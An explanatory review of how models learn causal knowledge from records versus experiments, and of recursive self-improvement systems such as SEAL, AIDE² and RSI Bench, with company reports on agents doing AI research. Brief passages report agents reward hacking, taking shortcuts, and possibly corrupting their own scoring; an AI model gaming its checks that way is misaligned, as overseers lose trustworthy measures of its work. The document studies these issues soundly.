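Records of people's actions can still mislead a model that imitates those people. In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) show this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens that one. A model learns from a long record of the expert's choices and their results, but the record doesn't include what the expert knew.

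The model predicts the expert perfectly well. It gives each box a probability of 1/2, and once it sees which box the expert opens, it expects a prize with certainty. The trouble starts when the model has to choose. It picks box 1 at random, adds this choice to the history, and then treats it as if the expert had made it:

P(prize in box 1 | opened box 1) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1

The 1 and the 0 are the chances that the expert would open box 1 if the prize were in box 1 or box 2. The model is now certain of a prize that it will find only half the time. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion. Their remedy is to treat the model's own choice as an intervention. Since the choice depended on nothing the expert knew, it is no evidence about the boxes, and both factors drop out:

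P(prize in box 1 | do(open box 1)) = ½

The model can still learn from what it finds inside.

Seeing the results of its choices may never correct the model's mistake. Ortega and colleagues also tried a version with five slot machines. The best one pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which is best, plays it 60% of the time, and plays each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose the model plays machine 3 and loses. If it treats its choice as the expert's, the choice multiplies the odds that machine 3 is the best, compared with any one of the others, by 0.6/0.1 = 6. The loss divides those odds by only 3, so they still double. In one run of 20 rounds, the model played the same wrong machine 19 times, although that machine paid out only five times. When the model treated its choices as interventions, it was mostly playing the best machine by the end of all three runs.

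A language model has the same problem, because its own words become part of the text it continues. If it guesses that a restaurant serves cheeseburgers, its next sentence will draw on that guess as if someone who knew the menu had written it. Ortega and colleagues add that if a model's output goes back into its training data, retraining will only confirm its delusions. This is another reason to doubt closed loops that don't filter their outputs.

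A developer can train a model to avoid the mistake if an expert is available. The model chooses, and the expert, who knows the hidden facts, then says what the right choice would have been. Training makes the expert's choice more likely, but the model's own choice stays in the history. A fixed record can't replace the expert, because it doesn't include what the expert would have done after a move the expert never made. Reinforcement learning avoids the mistake differently, because the agent's own actions don't count as evidence about the world in its mathematics.

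The problem also disappears if the record includes everything the expert's choice depended on. As Ortega and colleagues put it, "imitation requires knowing the reasons behind actions".

### Learning to experiment from other people's experiments

Scientific papers usually give reasons, and reading about someone else's experiment doesn't reduce it to an observation. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) use this point to answer the critics. They also tested whether a learner could learn from records alone how to experiment.

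Their systems had five variables, A to E, with different causal links each time. An expert program first set each variable directly and recorded what happened to the others. It then received a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and chose the best action based on what it had found. A network was trained to imitate records of this process, without acting itself. In all the training records, D had no influence on E, even indirectly. The researchers then let the network act in new systems where the strongest influence on E came from D or passed through it.

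The network came close to the best possible score. Its choices matched the expert's more often than those of several simpler rules, such as repeating the action that had given E its highest value or following correlations. In a harder version with ten variables, a signal marked the five that mattered. The network tested each of those five once and did not test the others, even for combinations of variables it had never seen anyone test.

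The network avoided self-delusion because this expert had no secret knowledge. The expert's first tests followed a fixed routine, and everything it relied on afterwards was in the record. In the two-box example, an equivalent expert would tap both boxes, listen for a croak and open the silent one. A model that imitates this expert learns to tap and listen, but it doesn't learn where the next prize is, so it can only guess if it isn't allowed to tap the boxes. In a follow-up experiment, Lampinen and colleagues confirmed that their network needed to intervene in each new system, not just observe it.

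They found something similar with Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights trained only to predict text. In each puzzle, one feature of an object, its colour, shape or texture, determined whether it earned a reward, and the model could alter objects to find out which feature mattered. After seeing four worked examples in which the reward always depended on one of the same two features, the model could solve puzzles that depended on the third, but only when the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning.

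These were small systems without causal loops, and the expert made almost no mistakes. Lampinen and colleagues expect that models trained by acting will generally learn better strategies than models trained only on records. Their experiments refute only the stronger claim that a passive learner can't acquire such strategies at all.

### What a capable agent must have learned

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an agent able to reach a wide range of goals must have learned what its actions cause, because anyone could recover that knowledge from its choices.

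Suppose the button on a vending machine delivers a drink with some fixed probability. An agent can succeed in two ways. It can step left and then get at most k drinks from 100 presses, or step right and then get more than k. A capable agent chooses whichever is more likely to succeed. If it goes right for every k below 70 and left for every k above, the button must work about 70% of the time. We can therefore work out the probability from the agent's choices, even if the agent never states it.

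More generally, suppose that for every goal of up to n steps, the agent succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would. Its choices then determine the probability P of any result of any action with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For example, if P is 0.5, δ is 0.1 and n is 101, the error is at most about 0.07. Richens and colleagues prove in a second theorem that an agent that pursues only immediate results does not need this knowledge.

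The main theorem requires an environment with a finite number of states and fixed rules, in which any state can lead to any other. It also assumes that the agent sees the whole state and never chooses at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes these last two assumptions, though its proof for agents that choose at random requires δ to be below one half. Anyone who accepts the big world hypothesis will doubt that an agent in the real world could be as capable as the theorem requires.

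Neither paper specifies how the agent must acquire its knowledge. Richens and colleagues' result holds for any method of training, and in their experiment the agent learned from a record of random actions in a system with 20 states. Random actions make an especially good record because they can't depend on hidden facts. The theorem therefore doesn't support Sutton's view that a learner has to act for itself, but it does mean that a model with a poor grasp of what actions cause will fail at many long tasks.

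An agent needs more causal knowledge to adapt to a changed environment than to pursue new goals in the old one. If a room's temperature and humidity both change whenever the agent opens a window, it can predict both without knowing whether one affects the other. But it would need to know this to predict the temperature after somebody installed a dehumidifier.

### How well current models experiment

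Tests from 2026 suggest that language models are better at interpreting experiments than at designing them. Developers have usually trained these models with reinforcement learning as well as on text, so the results can't show how much of the skill came from records alone.

*Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could find which variables directly affect an outcome. The variables had meaningless names, so a model could not get the answer from anything it had read. To test whether A has a direct effect, a model must change A and hold the other variables fixed, since A might affect the outcome only through B. When the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the results of such controlled experiments, it identified exactly the right causes in 14 of 15 systems, compared with 9 when the experiments left the other variables free to change. Of the errors the researchers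 could classify across 3,802 runs with 13 models, they traced 94.4% to the design of experiments rather than to the reasoning afterwards.

Given a five-step written procedure, three models ran controlled experiments, which they had never done unprompted. They found exactly the right causes in 87%, 73% and 40% of systems. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found them in every system without the procedure. A few lines of text can therefore teach a model to run the right kind of experiment, but not to run it as well as the strongest model does.

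*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) used more realistic stories, such as a greenhouse or data centre whose output had dropped. Each system had about 25 controls with familiar names, but the researchers assigned their effects at random, so a model could not rely on what it had read about real greenhouses. With 15 experiments, GPT-6 Astra both repaired the system and explained the causes correctly in 43% of cases, compared with 32% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 17% for Claude Opus 5.5. When the fault had two independent causes, none of the three repaired more than 6% of the systems. Models that tried a working repair almost always recommended it, so most failures happened earlier, when they were choosing what to try.

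Another part of the benchmark shows roughly how much new data add to what a model already knows. Claude Opus 5.5 got 49% of causal questions right when it could only guess from a description. It scored between 83% and 94% on a similar set of questions where it could collect data.

Older models did poorly in a test reported in *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (Deb, Shah and Krishnan, 2026). On a measure that penalises both missed and invented causal links, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 31.7% and GPT-5.4 scored 22.9%, while a classical algorithm scored 42.7%. Because random guessing scored 23.6%, the researchers treat the results as a check on the benchmark rather than an evaluation of the models.

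All these test systems are computer programs with hidden rules, so a model could practise designing experiments on thousands of them without any contact with the physical world, much as Absolute Zero practises programming. Astorga and colleagues took a step in this direction, but they trained the model to work out the consequences of rules it was given, not to discover the rules. Even a model that became excellent at discovering rules would still have to run an experiment, or read about one, to learn which rules hold in a real greenhouse.

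### Whether the learner has to carry out the experiment

Suppose the delivery company's records show that depots with a new sorting machine deliver parcels faster. The machine may help, or the company may have given it to its best depots first. If a memo shows that managers drew lots for the machines, the records are enough to tell whether the machine helps, even though nobody planned an experiment. A published trial from a similar company would also be good evidence. But if managers chose depots based on impressions they didn't record, and nobody has run a trial, then somebody probably has to install the machine in a few randomly chosen depots and measure what happens.

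That somebody doesn't have to be the model, because a result carries the same information about the machine whoever installed the machine, provided the record includes what they changed, what followed and how they chose the depots. Records of what people do often omit how the choice was made. An agent that chooses the depots itself has that information, and it can choose at random so that no hidden fact influences the choice. It can also run the trial that would settle its own uncertainty, whereas a reader depends on what other people decided to test.

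A reader also has to be able to do what the experimenter did. Differences between bodies make this hard for robots, as Javed argued, but a language model that reads which command repaired a server can type the same command. Whether the command will repair a different server depends on how similar the two servers are. If no record shows whether it will work, the model has to try the command or ask someone who has.

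## What self-directed improvement requires beyond generation

Even a model that can predict what a command will do must decide whether the command is worth running. In most of the experiments so far, people made such decisions. R-Zero's proposer wrote its own problems, but researchers chose mathematics as the subject, wrote the reward formulas and picked the benchmarks. A system directs its own improvement only to the extent that it makes these choices itself.

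### Seven steps

Suppose the delivery company's model sometimes treats an hour as 100 minutes. It adds 2 hours 45 minutes to 1 hour 30 minutes and gets 3 hours 75 minutes. To fix this without help, the system would have to go through seven steps:

| Step | What generated text can supply | What else the system needs |
|---|---|---|
| Find a weakness | A guess, based on what people have written about language models | A record of its answers and a way to tell which were wrong |
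| Choose a target | A list of possible aims, with reasons | Information about what users need, unless somebody has set the goal |
| Propose a change | Training examples, settings or new code | Nothing |
| Run it | The commands | A computer that executes them, with access to the weights or the harness |
| Measure the result | Test questions and marks | A measure that the change can't distort |
| Keep or discard the change | A decision | A copy of the old version, and enough test results to rule out luck |
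| Repeat | The next proposal | A memory of what it has tried, and more computing time |

Proposing an improvement is the only step that consists purely of generating text. The model could write 1,000 correct sums of times, or rewrite its harness so that a calculator does the adding, but neither has any effect until something trains the model on the sums or installs the new code.

Measurement is harder to automate than execution. If a model writes its own test, it may repeat its mistake in the answer key and mark an answer of "3 hours 75 minutes" as correct. Der Spiegel (2026) warns that a system that can't evaluate its own work may stop after the first loop.

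Test scores also vary by chance. If two equally good versions of a model each get about 70% on a test of 400 questions, their scores will typically differ by about 3 percentage points. A system that keeps every apparent gain will therefore accumulate changes that do nothing.

Such loops need a trusted measure, which largely determines where researchers have built them. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *System for Recursive Self-Improving Systems Themselves*, looked at 45 recent systems and found that 69% relied on a target that a machine can check, such as tests or an answer key. They also counted 55 loops across 22 subjects. All but two of the loops relied on tests, exact answers, simulations or the reproduction of a published result, and eight subjects had no loops. The ease of checking work by machine predicted where loops existed better than models' knowledge of the subject did.

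### A model that writes its own training data

SEAL, a system from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, comes close to a model that writes its own training. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, gave a 7-billion-weight Qwen model short passages from a reading-comprehension test. The training went like this:

1. The model reads a passage and writes a list of things that follow from it. This list is a "self-edit".
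2. A program fine-tunes a copy of the model on the passage and the list.
3. The copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it, and the program marks the answers against reference answers.
4. The program does this for five self-edits per passage and rewards the one that produced the best copy.
5. The program discards the copies and trains the original model to write more lists like the winners.

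The model therefore learns to take notes that it can learn from. Two rounds with 50 passages each required 500 trial trainings. The researchers then compared several kinds of training text on new passages (accuracy in per cent):

| Training text | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| Passage only | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| Passage and the model's own notes, before it learned to write them | 39.7 | 41.0 |
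| Passage and notes by GPT-4.1, a larger OpenAI model | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| Passage and the model's own notes, after it learned to write them (SEAL) | 47.0 | 43.8 |

Writing notes accounted for nearly half of the 13.5-point gain over training on a single passage alone. The rest came from learning which notes work. The model couldn't predict this in advance, so the program identified the useful notes by training on them and testing the result.

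In a second experiment, the self-edit was a training plan. A small Llama model saw a few examples of a visual puzzle from the ARC benchmark, then chose how to vary them, such as by rotating or flipping the grids, and set the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. After reinforcement learning, 72.5% of its plans led to a correct answer on new puzzles, up from 20%. However, the test used only eight puzzles, with five plans for each. The researchers had also selected puzzles that the model could solve with a good plan, and a plan designed by people solved all of them.

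SEAL meets the definition of recursive self-improvement in a limited sense, because the model gets better at writing the data for its next update. But the gains shrank quickly after two rounds. When Zweiger and colleagues applied one self-edit after another and kept every change, the model's accuracy on earlier passages also gradually fell. They suggest penalising updates that damage earlier knowledge, which would require the system to keep testing that knowledge.

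People supplied SEAL's passages, questions, reference answers and training method. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) notes that a self-edit could in principle be any code, including code that collects new data or changes the harness. SEAL limits self-edits to training data and settings, which a fixed procedure then applies. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write its own questions while it can still see the passage, much as SPICE's proposer does. However, the model could then reward itself for learning something it had misread.

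### An agent that rewrites another agent's code

AIDE², a system from Weco AI, changes the harness and leaves the weights alone. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes its two nested loops. In the inner loop, an agent has a fixed budget to try to improve programs, such as one that trains a small model. In the outer loop, another agent reads the inner agent's code and past results, then proposes a rewrite. The inner agent ran on Google's Gemini 3 Flash and the outer one on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

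The inner agent sees a public score for each program it writes, but its own grade comes from hidden data:

g(a) = average hidden score of the programs that agent a submits

A fixed rule keeps a rewrite only if its grade beats the best so far. The inner agent can't work directly towards the hidden scores, and because the budget is fixed, it can't raise its grade just by using more resources.

The main run lasted eight days and included the original agent and 99 proposed rewrites. The rule accepted seven, and the best grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749.

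The number of accepted rewrites is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose no rewrite made any difference and the grades varied only by chance. The k-th agent would then have a 1/k chance of being the best so far, so the expected number of accepted rewrites would be

1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2

Two further runs accepted two and four rewrites. Srikanth and colleagues acknowledge that a falsely accepted rewrite can derail the search.

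The better evidence comes from four benchmarks that were not used in the selection. The final agent matched or beat the engineers' agent on all four, including a weather forecasting task unlike any of the selection tasks. It now switched between five strategies instead of always working on its best program. It also worked from short summaries instead of its full history, which typically made its prompts 7 to 50 times shorter. But one accepted change, a rule meant to avoid choosing a program that had merely been lucky, never changed which program was chosen.

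The agents' rate of reward hacking also fell, from 55% to 32% on a separate set of programming tasks, though the test had only 38 cases. In one of the selection tasks, a scoring script crashed whenever a single test case failed, and the final agent repaired it. The repair helped, but an agent that can repair its own scoring might also be able to corrupt it.

Despite the paper's title, the main run does not establish recursive self-improvement, because the engineers' agent did all the rewriting and the improved agents never took its place. Srikanth and colleagues tested an improved agent in that role separately, in what they call an ignition test. The improved agent ran the outer loop for three runs of 50 steps, and the engineers' agent ran it for three more. Their average final grades were 0.780 and 0.782, respectively. The test showed no advantage for the improved agent, although three runs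 each are too few to rule one out.

Other systems do let an agent rewrite itself. In *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025), Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison describe an agent that edits its own code with no separate agent in charge. Its score on a sample of real software problems rose from 17% to 53%. They hoped that better coding would also make it better at improving itself. However, in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues found that agents with higher scores on coding benchmarks do not always have more potential for further self-improvement. A system that always builds on its highest scorer may therefore pass over a better starting point.

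### How much of the sequence current agents complete

Yi and Gosai (2026), in *Introducing RSI Bench*, describe a test by Scale AI, a company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers. Its 45 tasks cover ten areas of AI development, such as choosing training data and making models run faster. The agent receives a working baseline and a script for checking its progress. It can run experiments for the equivalent of up to 12 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip, and a hidden test then scores what it submits:

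score = 100 · (agent's result − baseline) / (best possible result − baseline)

If the baseline solves 11% of problems and the agent's version solves 74%, the score is 100 · 63/89, or about 71.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest average score of the 13 models, at 29.7. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 27.4. On pretraining tasks, no model averaged more than 6.2. Yi and Gosai conclude that recursive self-improvement has not arrived. They attribute the failures partly to agents stopping early, testing the wrong ideas and taking shortcuts.

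These scores measure progress toward a theoretical maximum that may be out of reach, so they don't mean that agents are 30% as good as human researchers. For a task scored by loss, the maximum is a loss of zero, which would require perfect prediction of every token. Cutting the loss from 3.0 to 2.8 could be a valuable result in pretraining but would score only about 7. The low pretraining score may therefore be partly due to the scale.

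The benchmark also leaves out part of the sequence, because people choose each task. It covers more of the sequence than SEAL or AIDE² in one respect, which is that the agent decides what to keep and when to stop:

| Step | SEAL | AIDE² | Agent on RSI Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a weakness | People chose passages the model didn't know | Outer agent, from earlier results | Agent, within the task |
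| Choose a target | People | People | People |
| Propose a change | Model | Outer agent | Agent |
| Run it | Fixed program | Fixed program | Agent, in a sandbox |
| Measure the result | Reference answers | Hidden scores | Supplied script, then a hidden test |
| Keep or discard | Fixed rule | Fixed rule | Agent |
| Repeat | Fixed schedule | Fixed schedule | Agent, until time runs out |

AI companies have also measured the share of their own research that agents can do. *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) covers results OpenAI reported in November. When its staff gave agents research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed 46% of them. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that they did so without human help. The agents succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved checking on training runs, but failed at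 about 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model. Researchers presumably don't give agents tasks they expect them to fail, so the completion rate for all two-to-four-hour research tasks could be lower.

OpenAI's earlier report *Research acceleration* (September 2026) shows where people are still involved in AI research. It divides the work into deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Use of agents had grown in every phase since January, but high-level planning still made up a minimal share of the text they produced. This measure may understate their role in planning, since a short plan can matter a great deal. Of the tasks that agents completed successfully and that would take a person four to eight hours, over half had needed someone to intervene at least once.

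In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* similarly distinguished carrying out experiments from choosing goals. Anthropic regularly gives its models a program that trains a small AI model and asks them to make it faster, so people set the goal and the measure in advance. The average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a speedup of 4 times.

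Anthropic also gave its agents the open research problem of training a strong model with a weaker one as its supervisor. A score of 0% meant doing no better than the weak supervisor, and 100% meant doing as well as a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and reached 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, at a cost of about $18,000. But the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models, and people had again chosen the problem and written the scoring method.

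Evidence about choosing directions is more mixed. Anthropic had its models suggest a next step at 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course, without showing them what followed. Another model, which could see how the session ended, preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time, up from 51% for a model released five months earlier. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a good choice, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) reports that by September, Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's model research and development, meaning that it could complete most of a task from a general instruction under human supervision.

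### Whether a person could run the proposals

All these agents write code, run it and use the result to decide what to try next. Because they act in this way, their successes are not evidence that a model could direct its own improvement by generating text alone.

Somebody has to run each experiment and return the result, even if the model has no computer of its own. A defender of generation could point out that a person might run the code and paste the results back, like the technician who heated the glue samples, but that person would then be acting in place of the agent.

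Whether this is practical depends on how many experiments there are and how long each takes. If a person took two minutes to start each of SEAL's 500 trial trainings and record its score, the work would take about 17 hours, which is manageable. AIDE² would be much harder. If each of its 100 agents wrote 60 programs on each of ten tasks, a person who spent two minutes on each program would need 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work. The system finished its run in eight days. Two minutes of human labour would add almost nothing to a training run that lasts a month.

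Anthropic's records suggest that removing the person who runs the model's code matters in practice. The amount of code each engineer added per day stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, then began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of suggesting it for an engineer to copy and paste. By the second quarter of 2026, it was eight times the 2024 level. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. The models also improved over the same period, so the figures can't isolate the effect of letting them run code.

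A stronger reply would be that a good enough model could predict the experiment's result without running it. One precedent is the Gödel machine, a theoretical design by Jürgen Schmidhuber. Ren and colleagues explain that it rewrites its own code only when it can prove that the rewrite will help. Such a machine would need no trial runs. Srikanth and colleagues note that these proofs are generally impractical, so later systems test their changes instead.

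In principle, a model could still do without experiments on itself, because the code, the data and the starting weights largely determine how a training run turns out. Like a proof checker's verdict, the result comes from computation and contains no new observation of the physical world. But calculating that result in full amounts to doing the training. To avoid this, a model would have to predict which changes will help, and current models don't seem to do that reliably enough. In AIDE²'s main run, Claude Opus 4.7 proposed 99 rewrites. Only seven beat the best earlier version, and some of the others failed to run.

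Computation can't always show whether a change helps. A test can show that the delivery company's model now adds times correctly, but someone has to ask the company's managers, or watch what they do, to learn whether they find the new version more useful.

### Whether the gains will compound

Suppose each round of improvement produces r times as much gain as the one before. If r is 0.8, the total gain can never exceed five times the first round's gain. If r is 1, 20 rounds produce 20 times the first gain, and if r is 1.1, they produce about 57 times as much. Many claims about recursive self-improvement amount to claiming that r will stay above 1.

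Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, doubts this. His *Lossy self-improvement* (2026) argues that the idea requires models to keep improving themselves, each version to produce bigger improvements than the last, and friction not to slow the process down. Lambert expects models to become central to AI development and to bring rapid progress, but he thinks that progress will be closer to linear than exponential. He also expects more agents and computing power to bring more repetition and waste.

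Lambert cites the "complexity brake", Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's idea that the better scientists understand intelligence, the harder further progress becomes. Lambert also thinks that the research that agents can automate is too narrow. An agent can work on lowering one number, such as a model's loss on a test, but a model with a lower loss isn't always more useful. The best researchers make many ideas work together and balance many measures at once. Lambert estimates that over 90% of the difficulty in post-training, the stage after pretraining, is in gaining the last 1% to 3% of performance without making the model worse at something else.

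Anthropic published its agents' 97% result a month after Lambert's essay. The result is strong evidence that agents can plan a series of experiments, but it doesn't answer Lambert, because the agents were working towards a single score that people had defined. The method also failed to carry over to full-size models, which is the kind of loss Lambert had in mind.

Anthropic, by contrast, argues that AI seldom advances through flashes of insight. It says that developers mostly make something bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and that Claude is already good at this. Research could go up to 20 times as fast even if people kept all the decisions about direction, provided those decisions took 5% of the work and everything else became almost instant. Anthropic adds that judgement may be another skill that models lack for a while and then acquire.

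That calculation gives a limit, and other bottlenecks could keep progress well below it. Experiments need chips and electricity, and Anthropic reports that code review has already become a bottleneck because Claude writes so much code. A one-off speedup also wouldn't show that r is above 1, because research could become 20 times as fast and then stay at that speed, or slow down as the remaining problems got harder.

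Anthropic describes three possible futures and thinks the evidence points towards the one in which people still set directions while efficiency gains compound. It considers it unlikely that progress will stall, and takes seriously the possibility that AI systems will design their own successors. OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated researcher, also under human supervision, by March 2028. Both companies sell these models and have reasons to be optimistic, though much of the evidence that people are still needed comes from their own reports.

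Outside researchers also interpret the trend differently. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that developers have for years used one generation of models to help write the code for the next. He said attempts to have models train and improve new systems had so far brought minor improvements and no big creative leaps. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, thinks companies are now much closer to such leaps and considers the project extremely dangerous.

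The available measurements are better evidence of the size of the gains than of r. On RSI Bench, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 29.7 and GPT-6 Astra 24.9, although OpenAI released them only about a month apart. That is fast progress, but OpenAI's staff, computing power and agents all contributed to it, and two scores aren't enough to show whether the next gain will be bigger. SEAL's gains shrank after two rounds, and AIDE²'s ignition test, the most direct test of whether an improved agent is better at making further improvements, was inconclusive.

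Even a large r would apply only to work whose pace is limited by computing speed. Anthropic accepts that more intelligence can't reveal what a drug does over decades of use. An automated laboratory could design a better trial and analyse the results in seconds, but it would still have to wait while patients took the drug.
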